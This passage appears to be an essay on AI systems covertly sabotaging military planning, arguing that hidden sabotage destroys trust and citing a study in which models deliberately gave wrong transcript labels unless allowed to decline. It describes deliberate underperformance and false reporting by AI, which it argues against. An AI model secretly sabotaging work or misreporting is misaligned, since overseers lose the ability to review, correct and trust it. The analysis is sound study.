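If the AI deliberately writes a bad plan without saying so, the president may send forces into battle with it. Nobody can review a hidden objection, and auditors may mistake the sabotage for a lack of skill. Once the president discovers it, he has reason to doubt everything else the AI has done, including its warnings of an enemy attack. Stalling did some good in South Korea in 2024, but a model that had learned to stall could do it in any operation, including a lawful defense of the country.

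An approved way to object may make hidden resistance less likely. When Lynch and colleagues let models decline to label a transcript, Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6 percent to 4.4 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 82.2 percent to 26.7 percent. Some models still gave false answers when they could have declined, so officials would have to check an AI's work for sabotage even if it had raised no objection.
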